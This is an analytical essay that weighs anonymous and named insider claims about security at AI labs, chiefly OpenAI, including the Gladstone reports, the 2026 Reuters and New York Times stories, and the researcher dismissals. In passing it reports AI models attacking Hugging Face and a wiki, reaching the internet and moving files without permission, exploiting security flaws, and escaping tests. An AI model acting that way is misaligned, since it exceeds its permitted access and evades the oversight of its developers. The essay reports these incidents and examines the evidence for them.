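Politicians' letters can make an insider claim look better supported than it is. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about "a slew of cybersecurity incidents" at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They repeated the story of two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models, but they cited the New York Times for the executives' reply, so the letter does not corroborate the newspaper's report. The lawmakers also wrote that the incidents appeared to come from "alignment issues with your models", meaning that the models had pursued aims their developers did not intend, so "cybersecurity" did not refer to thieves here. They asked OpenAI to answer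 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three dismissed researchers had shared and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

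## Judging anonymous testimony in the Gladstone AI reports

Saunders testified under his own name, so a senator could have asked him for the missing dates. Other insiders have talked only to interviewers who kept them anonymous. Readers then have to trust both the insider and the interviewer's choice of whom to ask and what to print. Two reports by Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials on AI, depend heavily on such interviews.

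### A report paid for by the State Department

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone, began briefing US officials on AI risks in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials told them the risks were another department's job, until they reached the State Department's nonproliferation bureau. In October 2022, after further briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered the 247-page report in February 2024. It came out the next month.

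On the first page of *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state that they alone are responsible for its contents and that their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. The department later told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult. The newspaper called the authors "U.S. government-backed researchers". The government did fund their work, but the phrase might lead readers to think that officials had checked the findings.

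Harris and colleagues spoke with more than 200 people over thirteen months. They list US, UK and Canadian officials, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at frontier developers. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* also lists experts on weapons of mass destruction and top executives of AI companies. The number of insiders who talked about security must therefore be well below 200, but the executive summary does not give it.

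### What employees believed about theft

The main finding on theft is a single sentence, which TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes in full. The finding is that many frontier developers had security that, in the "private judgment of many of their own technical staff", was "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker", meaning a long effort to steal intellectual property.

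The sentence reports an opinion, and "many" could mean eight people at three companies or eighty people at ten companies. "Technical staff" could include researchers who had never seen a security log as well as engineers who read them every day.

A sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker suggests a state, so the employees probably meant that their companies fell short of SL4. That is easy to believe, because *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites a security expert who often worked with the developers and thought that SL4 measures would take at least eighteen months to two years to put in place. But their claim does not cover theft by criminals or by the companies' own staff.

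The report's next sentence goes further, adding the authors' own inference that attempts to steal models are likely to succeed without direct government support, "if they have not already". By June 2024, Edouard Harris was telling The Washington Times that what American companies were developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis". In the 2025 report, Harris and Harris wrote that insiders in their earlier investigation had described state attackers regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

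The first report described a possible theft, while the authors' later account of the same investigation described regular theft. The authors may have held back in 2024 to protect a source, but the public text of the 2025 report gives no company, model or date for any theft of weights. Until the authors explain the difference, the 2024 wording is the safer guide to what their interviews support.

### How a remark became a finding

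Gladstone's testimony came from what Harris and Harris describe as a "network of insiders" at the top developers, not from a random sample of employees. They say their interest began in 2020 with conversations with friends at OpenAI. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers' course would avoid catastrophe. People with such doubts had more reason to talk to Gladstone than satisfied engineers did.

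The questions may also have encouraged people to report worries. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the interviewers asked people what risks kept them up at night. If that was the actual question, and not a journalist's summary, it gave them little opportunity to say that their company's access controls worked well.

Fear may have kept some of the best-informed critics from speaking, even to Gladstone. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over important decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

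Gladstone AI chose which remarks to print and how to describe them. It left out the speakers' names and usually the company names. For example, the phrase "lax approach to safety", quoted in TIME, is the report's description of one person's worry, and readers cannot recover what the employee said.

One claim in the 2025 report loses its attribution between the body and the executive summary. In the summary, Harris and Harris write in their own voice that all frontier developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. Some thirty pages later, the report gives almost the same words as the assessment of one former defence official. He had long experience of counterintelligence, but the report does not say that he had worked at an AI developer or seen evidence of a particular intrusion.

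The same official said that legislators would push for much tighter controls if they understood how exposed the developers were. Near the start of the report, a former executive of the US Defense Department's Defense Innovation Unit makes a very similar remark about one unnamed developer. The two are probably the same man, described differently, but a reader would naturally count two sources. "One former OpenAI researcher" also appears several times, on security flaws, executives' motives and the board, and could be one person or three.

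Harris and Harris could have given more detail about the testimony behind their security claims without naming anyone, as they did on other subjects. They say they relied on 12 current or former researchers to estimate how likely researchers thought it was that humans would lose control of AI. They also compared researchers who had a financial interest in the developers with those who didn't. When one researcher's harsh opinion of a chief executive surprised them, they asked several other people who had dealt with that executive and reported that most broadly agreed. They describe no such count or second round of interviews for their security claims.

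### Observations, opinions and office jokes

The remarks in the two reports and the authors' interviews differ a great deal in how close the speaker was to the facts.

| Remark | How the speaker knew | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took laptops to Starbucks and worked there, in The Washington Times | Jeremie Harris does not say who saw it | Very little, because he names no company |
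| A security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no similar Chinese model had appeared, in The Washington Times | An insider relayed the conversation to Edouard Harris | Very little, for the same reason |
| Colleagues joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab", in Harris and Harris | A researcher heard the joke at work | Only whether people told it |
| China obtained unpublished Google research and let university students read it, in Harris and Harris | A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases | Google's or the government's files, though the official gives no date |
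| Gladstone's team received updates on confidential training runs as early as 2020, in Harris and Harris | The authors received them | The authors' own dated messages |
| OpenAI recorded a flaw that let any employee copy out model weights, in Harris and Harris | Someone told a former OpenAI researcher about it | The entries in OpenAI's Slack channels and internal documents |

The Starbucks story may be less serious than it sounds, because a laptop in a café may only show a screen from a well-guarded server instead of holding confidential research. The security official's reasoning, if the insider relayed it correctly, was poor, because a spy agency could steal a model and keep the theft secret. But the official's poor reasoning does not show that the company had weak defences.

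The joke is evidence of what staff suspected, and the researcher who repeated it said only that someone was "probably" spying on their work. Harris and Harris write that such concerns "were justified" and cite public cases, including phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. These cases show that Chinese spies and thieves were interested in American technology companies, but none involved the theft of model weights.

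The authors' own experience is better evidence than most of what they collected, because they are named, received the information themselves, and had no official position at the time. It shows that people at frontier developers talked too freely about confidential research in 2020, but it is weak evidence about how secure the model weights were.

### The two flaws at OpenAI

The most useful anecdote in the 2025 report comes from a former OpenAI researcher who described two security flaws. The first could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. Harris and Harris redacted the explanation of how it worked. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, discovered the second. The researcher believed it would have let any employee copy weights from OpenAI's servers undetected.

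A thief could have used the first flaw to reach the weights and the second to remove them. The researcher said that security teams and managers knew of both, but that months passed without a fix. He did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them.

This goes further than Saunders's testimony, which left open whether an engineer could have got the weights out unnoticed and whether anyone had reported the problem. But the researcher may be one of the former employees who have spoken publicly, so his account does not necessarily corroborate theirs. He also learned of the second flaw from others. The red teamers' report should show whether they had copied a large file without setting off an alarm or had only concluded that it was possible.

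Harris and Harris reason that if they had heard about the flaws, adversaries such as China probably knew too. That is a guess, because the researcher chose to tell Gladstone, and a foreign spy would have needed some other way to find out.

In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they seemed outdated. The redactions and lack of dates make the uncertainty understandable, although OpenAI could have searched its own records for reports of flaws that exposed model weights. The claims may well be outdated. Harris and Harris themselves write that most American frontier developers had improved their security "somewhat" since the first report, though not enough to stop a state attacker.

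### The authors' aims and their critics

According to TIME, the 2024 Gladstone report proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. It also urged the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Mark Beall, the third author, left Gladstone to found a political fund that campaigns for AI safety laws, and it launched on the day the report came out. Gladstone's business is briefing officials about AI, and the report called for heavy spending on educating them about it.

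None of this suggests that the authors invented or distorted what people told them. The Harris brothers had run an AI start-up and told TIME they loved the industry's habit of moving fast. But authors who already believe security is poor are likely to pursue a story about an unfixed flaw, and may see no reason to write about one that the company fixed in a day.

Harris and Harris included some disagreement. After writing that most executives underestimate state espionage, they added a former OpenAI researcher's objection that the company's leaders understood the danger and did not care, along with his admission that this was "just my guess". But his view was harsher than theirs, and they quoted nobody who thought a developer's defences were adequate.

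Some interviewees had policy aims. While Jeremie Harris was touring one developer's offices, a researcher took him aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research. A source who hopes to change policy through a report can still describe a flaw accurately, but has a reason to choose the most alarming example.

Critics of the 2024 report mostly discussed its tone and proposals. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would push that work to Europe.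 The Harrises accepted that many in the industry would find their proposals overzealous, and said they had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to the ban on publishing weights. According to the report, some recommendations "may be flawed" and experts should vet them.

On security, Allen largely agreed with Gladstone. He told Perrigo in 2025 that criminal gangs had already hacked into the chip company Nvidia and reached its intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. His argument does not depend on Gladstone's anonymous sources, so it separately supports the view that a state could probably get into AI developers' systems. In The Washington Times, Google DeepMind responded to the findings only by saying that it took security seriously.

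### How far the interviews can be trusted

The interviews are good evidence that worry about theft was common among the insiders who spoke to Gladstone, but much weaker evidence of how common it was among employees in general. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, and 100 of them think its security is inadequate. If 30 per cent of the worried employees talk to an interviewer but only 1 per cent of the others do, the interviewer will meet 30 worried people and 9 others. More than three-quarters of the interviewees will be worried, compared with a tenth of the staff. The interviewer could truthfully write that "many" staff thought the security inadequate whether 100 or 900 of them did.

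Even an accurate count of worried employees would not show how large the weakness was. A hundred people may worry over one flaw they all read about in the same Slack channel, or each may have found a different one. Pooling their remarks removes the details that would distinguish these cases, namely which company and asset were involved, how many people could reach the asset, and for how long.

Gladstone could publish some of this information without exposing anyone, such as how many of its interviewees had worked at a frontier developer, how many of those had worked in security, and how many interviewees described a flaw they had seen themselves. Twenty people at four companies who had each seen a flaw would be much stronger evidence than two researchers who had seen the same flaw and eighteen people who had heard about it.

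## Weighing the 2026 reports that OpenAI ignored security warnings

Readers of the Gladstone reports had to trust Gladstone's account of what insiders said. News reports also rely on unnamed insiders, but reporters sometimes read the documents behind a story, and they usually ask the company to respond. In autumn 2026 the New York Times and Reuters each reported that OpenAI's leaders had put speed ahead of employees' warnings about security.

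The Times has better proof that employees gave a warning, because its reporters read the messages. But that warning was mainly about monitoring models during tests. Reuters described weaknesses that would be more useful to a thief, but it relied on accounts from five people. OpenAI says it has since tightened some of the practices they described.

### The emails to executives

In a New York Times article that The Straits Times also carried, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported that two employees had emailed OpenAI executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company then added no security measures.

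The evidence for these statements is uneven. The reporters saw messages containing the warning. They give no source for the executives' answer, though it may be in the same messages, because the article mentions "exchanges" between the two sides. The only evidence that no new measures were taken is the two employees' word, and they may not have known about every change the security team made.

The reporters also don't reveal who supplied the messages. If the two employees did, they could have left out a later one in which an executive agreed to do more, and the reporters might not know it existed. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, so the two men's messages might show whether anyone followed up.

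It is also unclear whether the warning was about theft. The article describes monitoring during testing "to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models". *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026), a nearly complete Chinese retelling, took this to mean that without proper monitoring OpenAI could neither measure the models' abilities nor keep them safe. Another Chinese retelling, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), took it as a description of what the tests were for. On either reading, "secure" could mean protecting the models from theft or containing them.

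The Times also saw other messages that relate more closely to theft. According to 凤凰网, employees asked in them whether the software OpenAI uses to manage its daily security had vulnerabilities. 杨 instead reports the two employees' claim that colleagues had complained of such vulnerabilities, and does not mention the messages. This makes the allegation seem stronger, and the evidence for it weaker, than in 凤凰网's fuller account.

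The two employees also said that colleagues had raised worries about testing for months, and that OpenAI either dismissed these worries or acted too slowly. "Too slowly" implies that the company sometimes acted. Since executives answered the emails, "overruled" would be more accurate than the headline's "ignored".

OpenAI's own disclosures support part of the warning. In September 2026 it reported that a review found earlier cases of models reaching the internet without permission, which nobody had noticed at the time. This is good corroboration of poor monitoring because it doesn't come from the two employees. Modern Action's *OpenAI received warnings about model security breaches* (2026), citing Axios, summarises an OpenAI technical report that points to a different failing, in which alerts showed that models were exploiting security flaws but OpenAI didn't act on them.

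Some of the incidents may also be relevant to the risk of theft. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models moved files to the open internet without permission. If a model can do this, a thief with access to the same network might be able to as well. But the account doesn't identify the files or give their size.

### What five people told Reuters

Reuters published its investigation on 3 November. In the copy that AsiaOne carried, five people familiar with the matter describe warnings that began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees told top leaders and the board that controls were very lax. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily.

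Much of the concern was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that held most of its code. A monorepo makes work across projects easier, but *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) points out that it does not isolate projects from one another as separate repositories do. A thief may therefore need only one account, either a dishonest employee's or one stolen from an honest employee. Wide permissions also make theft harder to notice, because an employee who opens an unrelated project's code breaks no rule.

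If the shared repository contained important training methods, OpenAI did not meet even SL2 on this point, because RAND expects a company at that level to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

The repository was so dense and complicated that it may have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Companies also give their own coding agents broad, lasting access, as Plumb notes, so an attacker who takes over an employee's agent may not need to break into the repository separately.

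In its corrections, OpenAI says it keeps the weights, other critical details of its models and much of its most sensitive work out of the shared repository. If this was also true when the sources worked there, a thief with an ordinary account could not have taken a finished model from the repository. The thief might still have learned valuable training methods, depending on what OpenAI counts as critical and how much sensitive work was still in the repository.

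The five people also said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Such notes can be more useful to a rival than code, because someone who steals code has to work out which details matter, whereas a researcher's notes may explain which change improved a model and which experiments failed. The rival could then avoid repeating those experiments. Both services belong to other companies and work over the internet, so a thief with a stolen login might not need to enter OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters's sources agrees.

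Poor review of internal tools could let a thief get around otherwise good access controls. A tool for testing models needs permission to access the model it tests. If a researcher changes the tool in a hurry and leaves it open to colleagues, those colleagues may be able to reach the model through the tool without having permission themselves. Saunders's claim that engineers could "bypass access controls" might describe this kind of flaw, though that is a guess.

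Summaries of the Reuters article describe the problem with the tools differently. In Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three sources say that researchers' changes to the tools did not always go through regular security reviews. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not regularly review the environments in which it tested models. A company could review its tools every three months and still miss a dangerous change made the day after a review. OpenAI says it now reviews internal tools regularly, which addresses the complaint about irregular reviews but not necessarily the one about unreviewed changes.

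### How many people saw each thing

The number of sources and the quality of the evidence vary from one statement to the next, even within the same article.

| Statement | What supports it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives about monitoring | Messages that Times reporters read | Months before July 2026 |
| Executives answered that tests had to go ahead quickly | No stated source, perhaps the same messages | Months before July 2026 |
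| OpenAI added no security measures in response | The two employees | Months before July 2026 |
| Employees warned leaders and the board about security | Five people | From before late 2022 |
| Anyone with code access could see details of many projects | Five people; OpenAI disputes how much the repository holds | No clear dates |
| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack | Five people | "In the past" |
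| Internal testing tools did not get regular security reviews | Three people | Before OpenAI's current reviews |
| An executive moved a quarter of production engineers to security work | One person; OpenAI has published a similar figure | August 2026 |

Five sources are much better than one only if they learned of the matter separately. Suppose each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If each has firsthand knowledge and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in 3,000. If they all heard the story from the same colleague, the chance is still one in five.

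The sources probably had direct knowledge of the repository. Anyone with code access could have seen how much that access let them reach, and OpenAI, in its reply, disputes what the repository contained but not that it existed. That five people agree is therefore strong evidence that access was broad. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign government could have got in easily, because that is a judgement about attackers and about defences the sources may not have known about.

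Far fewer people would have been present when an employee warned the board. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo had been public for more than two years when Reuters published, and some of its five sources may have had that memo in mind. If so, they were describing a known case rather than a new one. "Familiar with the matter" could again mean only that someone had heard about it at work. Reuters could have protected its sources and still reported how many of them had warned the board themselves.

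A later OpenAI announcement supports one source's claim about reassigned engineers. The source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI announced on 2 November that 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in its last security sprint. The source was probably well informed about that effort, unless they took the figure from the announcement. The similar figures do not make the other four sources more reliable about events in 2022.

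Fortune (2026) describes an earlier Reuters story, based on unnamed OpenAI employees, about a swarm of the company's agents that had targeted a wiki. The employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared, and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The confirmation is a reason to trust Reuters's choice of sources, though the November article may rely on different people. Whether employees were pressured remains unresolved, partly because they blamed executives and the denial concerned lawyers.

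The November article opens with former employees who were not surprised that someone had hidden a recording device at OpenAI. Their reaction is weak evidence, because people often find an event predictable once it has happened. Tighter limits on who can read code also would not have kept a microphone out of a conference room.

### Whether OpenAI chose speed over security

Some employees concluded from their talks with OpenAI's leaders that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Even if the employees remember the conversations perfectly, that is an inference about management's priorities.

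Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made a similar point under his own name. In a post on X quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure, even from the greatest adversaries of the United States. DePue left recently enough to know how the company had been working in 2026, and readers can judge his record, which they cannot do with an anonymous source. But his remark is about AI leaders in general and identifies no weakness or decision that someone could check. If DePue was also one of Reuters's five sources, his post does not bring the number of sources to six.

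Reuters's sources acknowledged that stricter controls could take up engineers' time, slow research and complicate plans to sell shares to the public. Reuters also reported that relatively open research helps OpenAI and Anthropic recruit staff and encourages creative work. Executives may have understood the risk of theft and accepted it for these reasons.

By late September 2026 OpenAI had given up some speed. 凤凰网 reports that it paused training its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns. So DePue's "can't" was too strong, at least for OpenAI. But the company slowed down in response to its models' behavior, after they had attacked outsiders. It might not accept the same delay to protect research secrets that, as far as it knows, nobody has stolen.

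### Old weaknesses and current ones

Reuters's sources mostly described how OpenAI used to work, and the company mostly replied by describing how it works now, so both can be right. An employee who left in 2023 may remember the research notes accurately without knowing who can open them today, and a current list of permissions would not show who could open them in 2023.

In 2024 Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT", according to The Star. His claim is compatible with complaints from the same years, because a company can spend heavily on security and still leave its research notes too widely available. Employees who work on security are among the people most likely to notice such a problem.

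At least part of the repository problem lasted into 2026, when outside researchers took over an employee's account and used it to reach the shared repository. They stopped before reading the code, so they did not establish how many projects the account could open. By then OpenAI had been limiting access to some projects for at least a year. Anyone repeating the Reuters claims at the end of 2026 should therefore use the past tense for everything except the repository's existence, and add that outsiders don't know how much it still exposes.

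The emails in the Times date from months before July 2026, so they are better evidence about OpenAI's recent practices. They too could soon be out of date, because OpenAI told the newspaper in September that it was changing how it secured its research and testing.

### Claims about other developers

Most of the detailed insider accounts concern OpenAI, and there are few comparable accounts from its rivals. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a public talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The speaker's experience defending an AI company makes the warning better informed than a typical researcher's would be, though the speaker said that some people in the audience had much more experience. The speaker blamed part of the problem on companies' incentives. The talk's main claim is a forecast about the industry, which does not show that Anthropic had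 a particular flaw.

Kokotajlo told the Times that OpenAI's security seemed very bad and that other AI companies were not much better. He had worked at OpenAI, so he had no inside view of its competitors. Harris and Harris make a still broader claim, that China has penetrated every frontier developer, but they do not name any. The 2024 Right to Warn letter, which two people from Google DeepMind signed, is about reporting channels, not stolen models. None of these statements contains a specific allegation that someone could check at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

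The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July 2026 and stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computer systems. These disclosures came from the companies rather than from insiders, and they concern control of the models, so they are not evidence that a thief could have copied the weights.

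The imbalance may partly reflect where reporters have looked. OpenAI's models were involved in more known cases of worrying behaviour than any other company's, which gave journalists a reason to look for critics there. A rival with fewer public critics may have better security, or it may only have happier staff, stricter confidentiality agreements or fewer reporters calling its former employees. The number of complaints about OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its secrets are easier to steal than its rivals'.

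## What insiders stand to gain or lose by speaking

Insiders who speak publicly are not a random sample of those who know something. An engineer who has found a serious flaw may keep quiet to protect a job or a stake in the company, while a colleague who only heard about the flaw may speak because they have less to lose and a cause to promote. These incentives help explain who speaks, when, and how vaguely, but they are a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

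### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a lot of money by criticising it. That month Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for some employees was worth millions of dollars.

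Kokotajlo refused to sign. He later said that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much for an opinion they did not hold, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though much weaker evidence that he was right.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI such powers. He may have signed them without studying the details. Even if OpenAI never used the provision, it could have discouraged employees from speaking.

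Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms they had signed, unless the company had agreed not to disparage them either, but they still had to keep the company's secrets.

That remaining duty of confidentiality limits what they can say about security. A former employee may now say publicly that OpenAI guarded its models badly, but naming the system that had a flaw, or publishing the message in which someone reported it, could still breach a confidentiality agreement. The claims former employees can make most freely are therefore the hardest to check. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details.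 Some may have had none, but a careful person who knew details and was bound by a contract would have written much the same letter.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

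The complaint was about who could talk to regulators and did not allege that anyone could steal OpenAI's models. If it was accurate, an employee who read the contract literally would have thought they needed the company's permission even to report confidentially to the government. The wording of the contracts would not show how many people kept quiet because of them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

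On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published their letter to the company's oversight bodies, denying wrongdoing and saying the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

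Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR. Korbak said the company's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him they no longer trusted him (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He responded to the charge by saying, "talking to METR was my job".

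The three gave separate accounts of what they had done, and different records would test each one.

| Researcher | The researcher's account | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR | His messages to METR and the rules then in force for the investigation |
| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. It had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Her requests to the IT department and the mailbox's access log |
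| Balesni | He discussed keeping AI models open to monitoring with people at other companies. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it | The original and edited material, and his managers' replies |

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such models. That would be a plausible reason not to leak the story, but it does not address the rest of OpenAI's charge.

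OpenAI has described that charge only in general terms. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This implies that the sharing was part of the charge, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to Forlini. It also did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement of 9 October, which said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

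Later reports were more specific. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so it does not show what the researchers wrote. But the messages themselves would be the best evidence, and they may no longer exist, which could hurt the researchers as much as the company.

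The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, but their letter is more cautious. They wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and that Korbak had made "every effort" to follow policies the company was still developing. Someone can sincerely believe this and still have broken a rule, and a company can punish people for breaking a rule it had never made clear.

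Aschenbrenner, too, said in 2024 that he had edited a document before sharing it. An important question in both cases is whether the edited material was still confidential, but the public has not seen it.

Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the 2026 dispute. OpenAI has not released its investigation's findings, the policies it relied on, or a description of the information at issue. The researchers have not released their messages or the edited documents, and doing so might expose them to a new accusation of mishandling information.

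The timing is only weak evidence of retaliation. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that all three had posted in September about safety or about slowing the industry down. But the researchers themselves say 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company's chief scientist was one of them, so support for slowing down cannot by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed these three. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated colleagues who talked just as freely to METR or Redwood but had not criticised the company. If OpenAI knew about those conversations and did nothing, retaliation would look more likely.

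This dispute is more about safety and disclosure than theft, and the accusation of a leak came from the company. Wang's account of the mailbox is the detail most relevant to access controls. If she is right, an employee could still read an executive's email after asking the company to remove her access. She was defending herself rather than campaigning about security, so she had little reason to exaggerate the weakness, though she did have a reason to blame the IT department. The date of her request would show whether the delay lasted hours or months.

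The dismissals could still discourage people from reporting security weaknesses that a thief could exploit. A security engineer who wants an outside expert's opinion on a flaw now has to consider that OpenAI may inspect private phones, and the engineer may not know which conversations the company forbids. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The contracts could reduce that risk if they let employees speak to the assessors without a manager's approval.

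### Publicity, policy and new employers

Speaking out can also bring rewards. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the letter with bringing together three US senators with very different views of AI behind one bill. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Coxon's warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed.

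Employees who want a new law can see how much a dramatic resignation may achieve, which may tempt them to leave out reassuring facts. But people who discovered a real danger would probably want a law too, so wanting one is no reason to assume that their claims are false.

A move to a competitor raises similar doubts. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had neglected safety. According to *openai exodus*, one of his complaints was that OpenAI had broken its promises of computing power for his team. He joined Anthropic later that month. Criticising OpenAI could have helped his next employer, but the neglect he described would also have been a good reason to change jobs. The promises and the computing power his team received are matters of record, regardless of where he works now.

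Previous jobs can affect what insiders consider normal. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. People with that experience may regard close contact with outside evaluators as a normal part of safety work. If so, the three could have misjudged what OpenAI allowed without intending to help a competitor.

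Grievance is harder to interpret. Dismissal gives a former employee a reason to hurt the company, but it also means the company can no longer threaten to fire them. A bitter former employee may be exaggerating, or may be saying what they had believed for years but kept quiet about for fear of losing their job. A message from before the dismissal that makes the same claim would help distinguish these cases.

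### Aschenbrenner's essays and fund

Aschenbrenner has made far more money since leaving OpenAI than most other critics of the company. In June 2024, two months after his dismissal, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on how soon AGI might arrive and why the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also launched an investment fund with the same name. Goldman reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. Its investments included chip makers and power companies that stood to benefit from the growth of AI. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in the fund.

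Opinions of Aschenbrenner's motives vary. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worried about AI's dangers thought he had "sold out". His friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, argued that Aschenbrenner was backing a sincere prediction with his own money and using the fund to gain influence in finance. Whichever view is right, it doesn't affect the security memo Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023.

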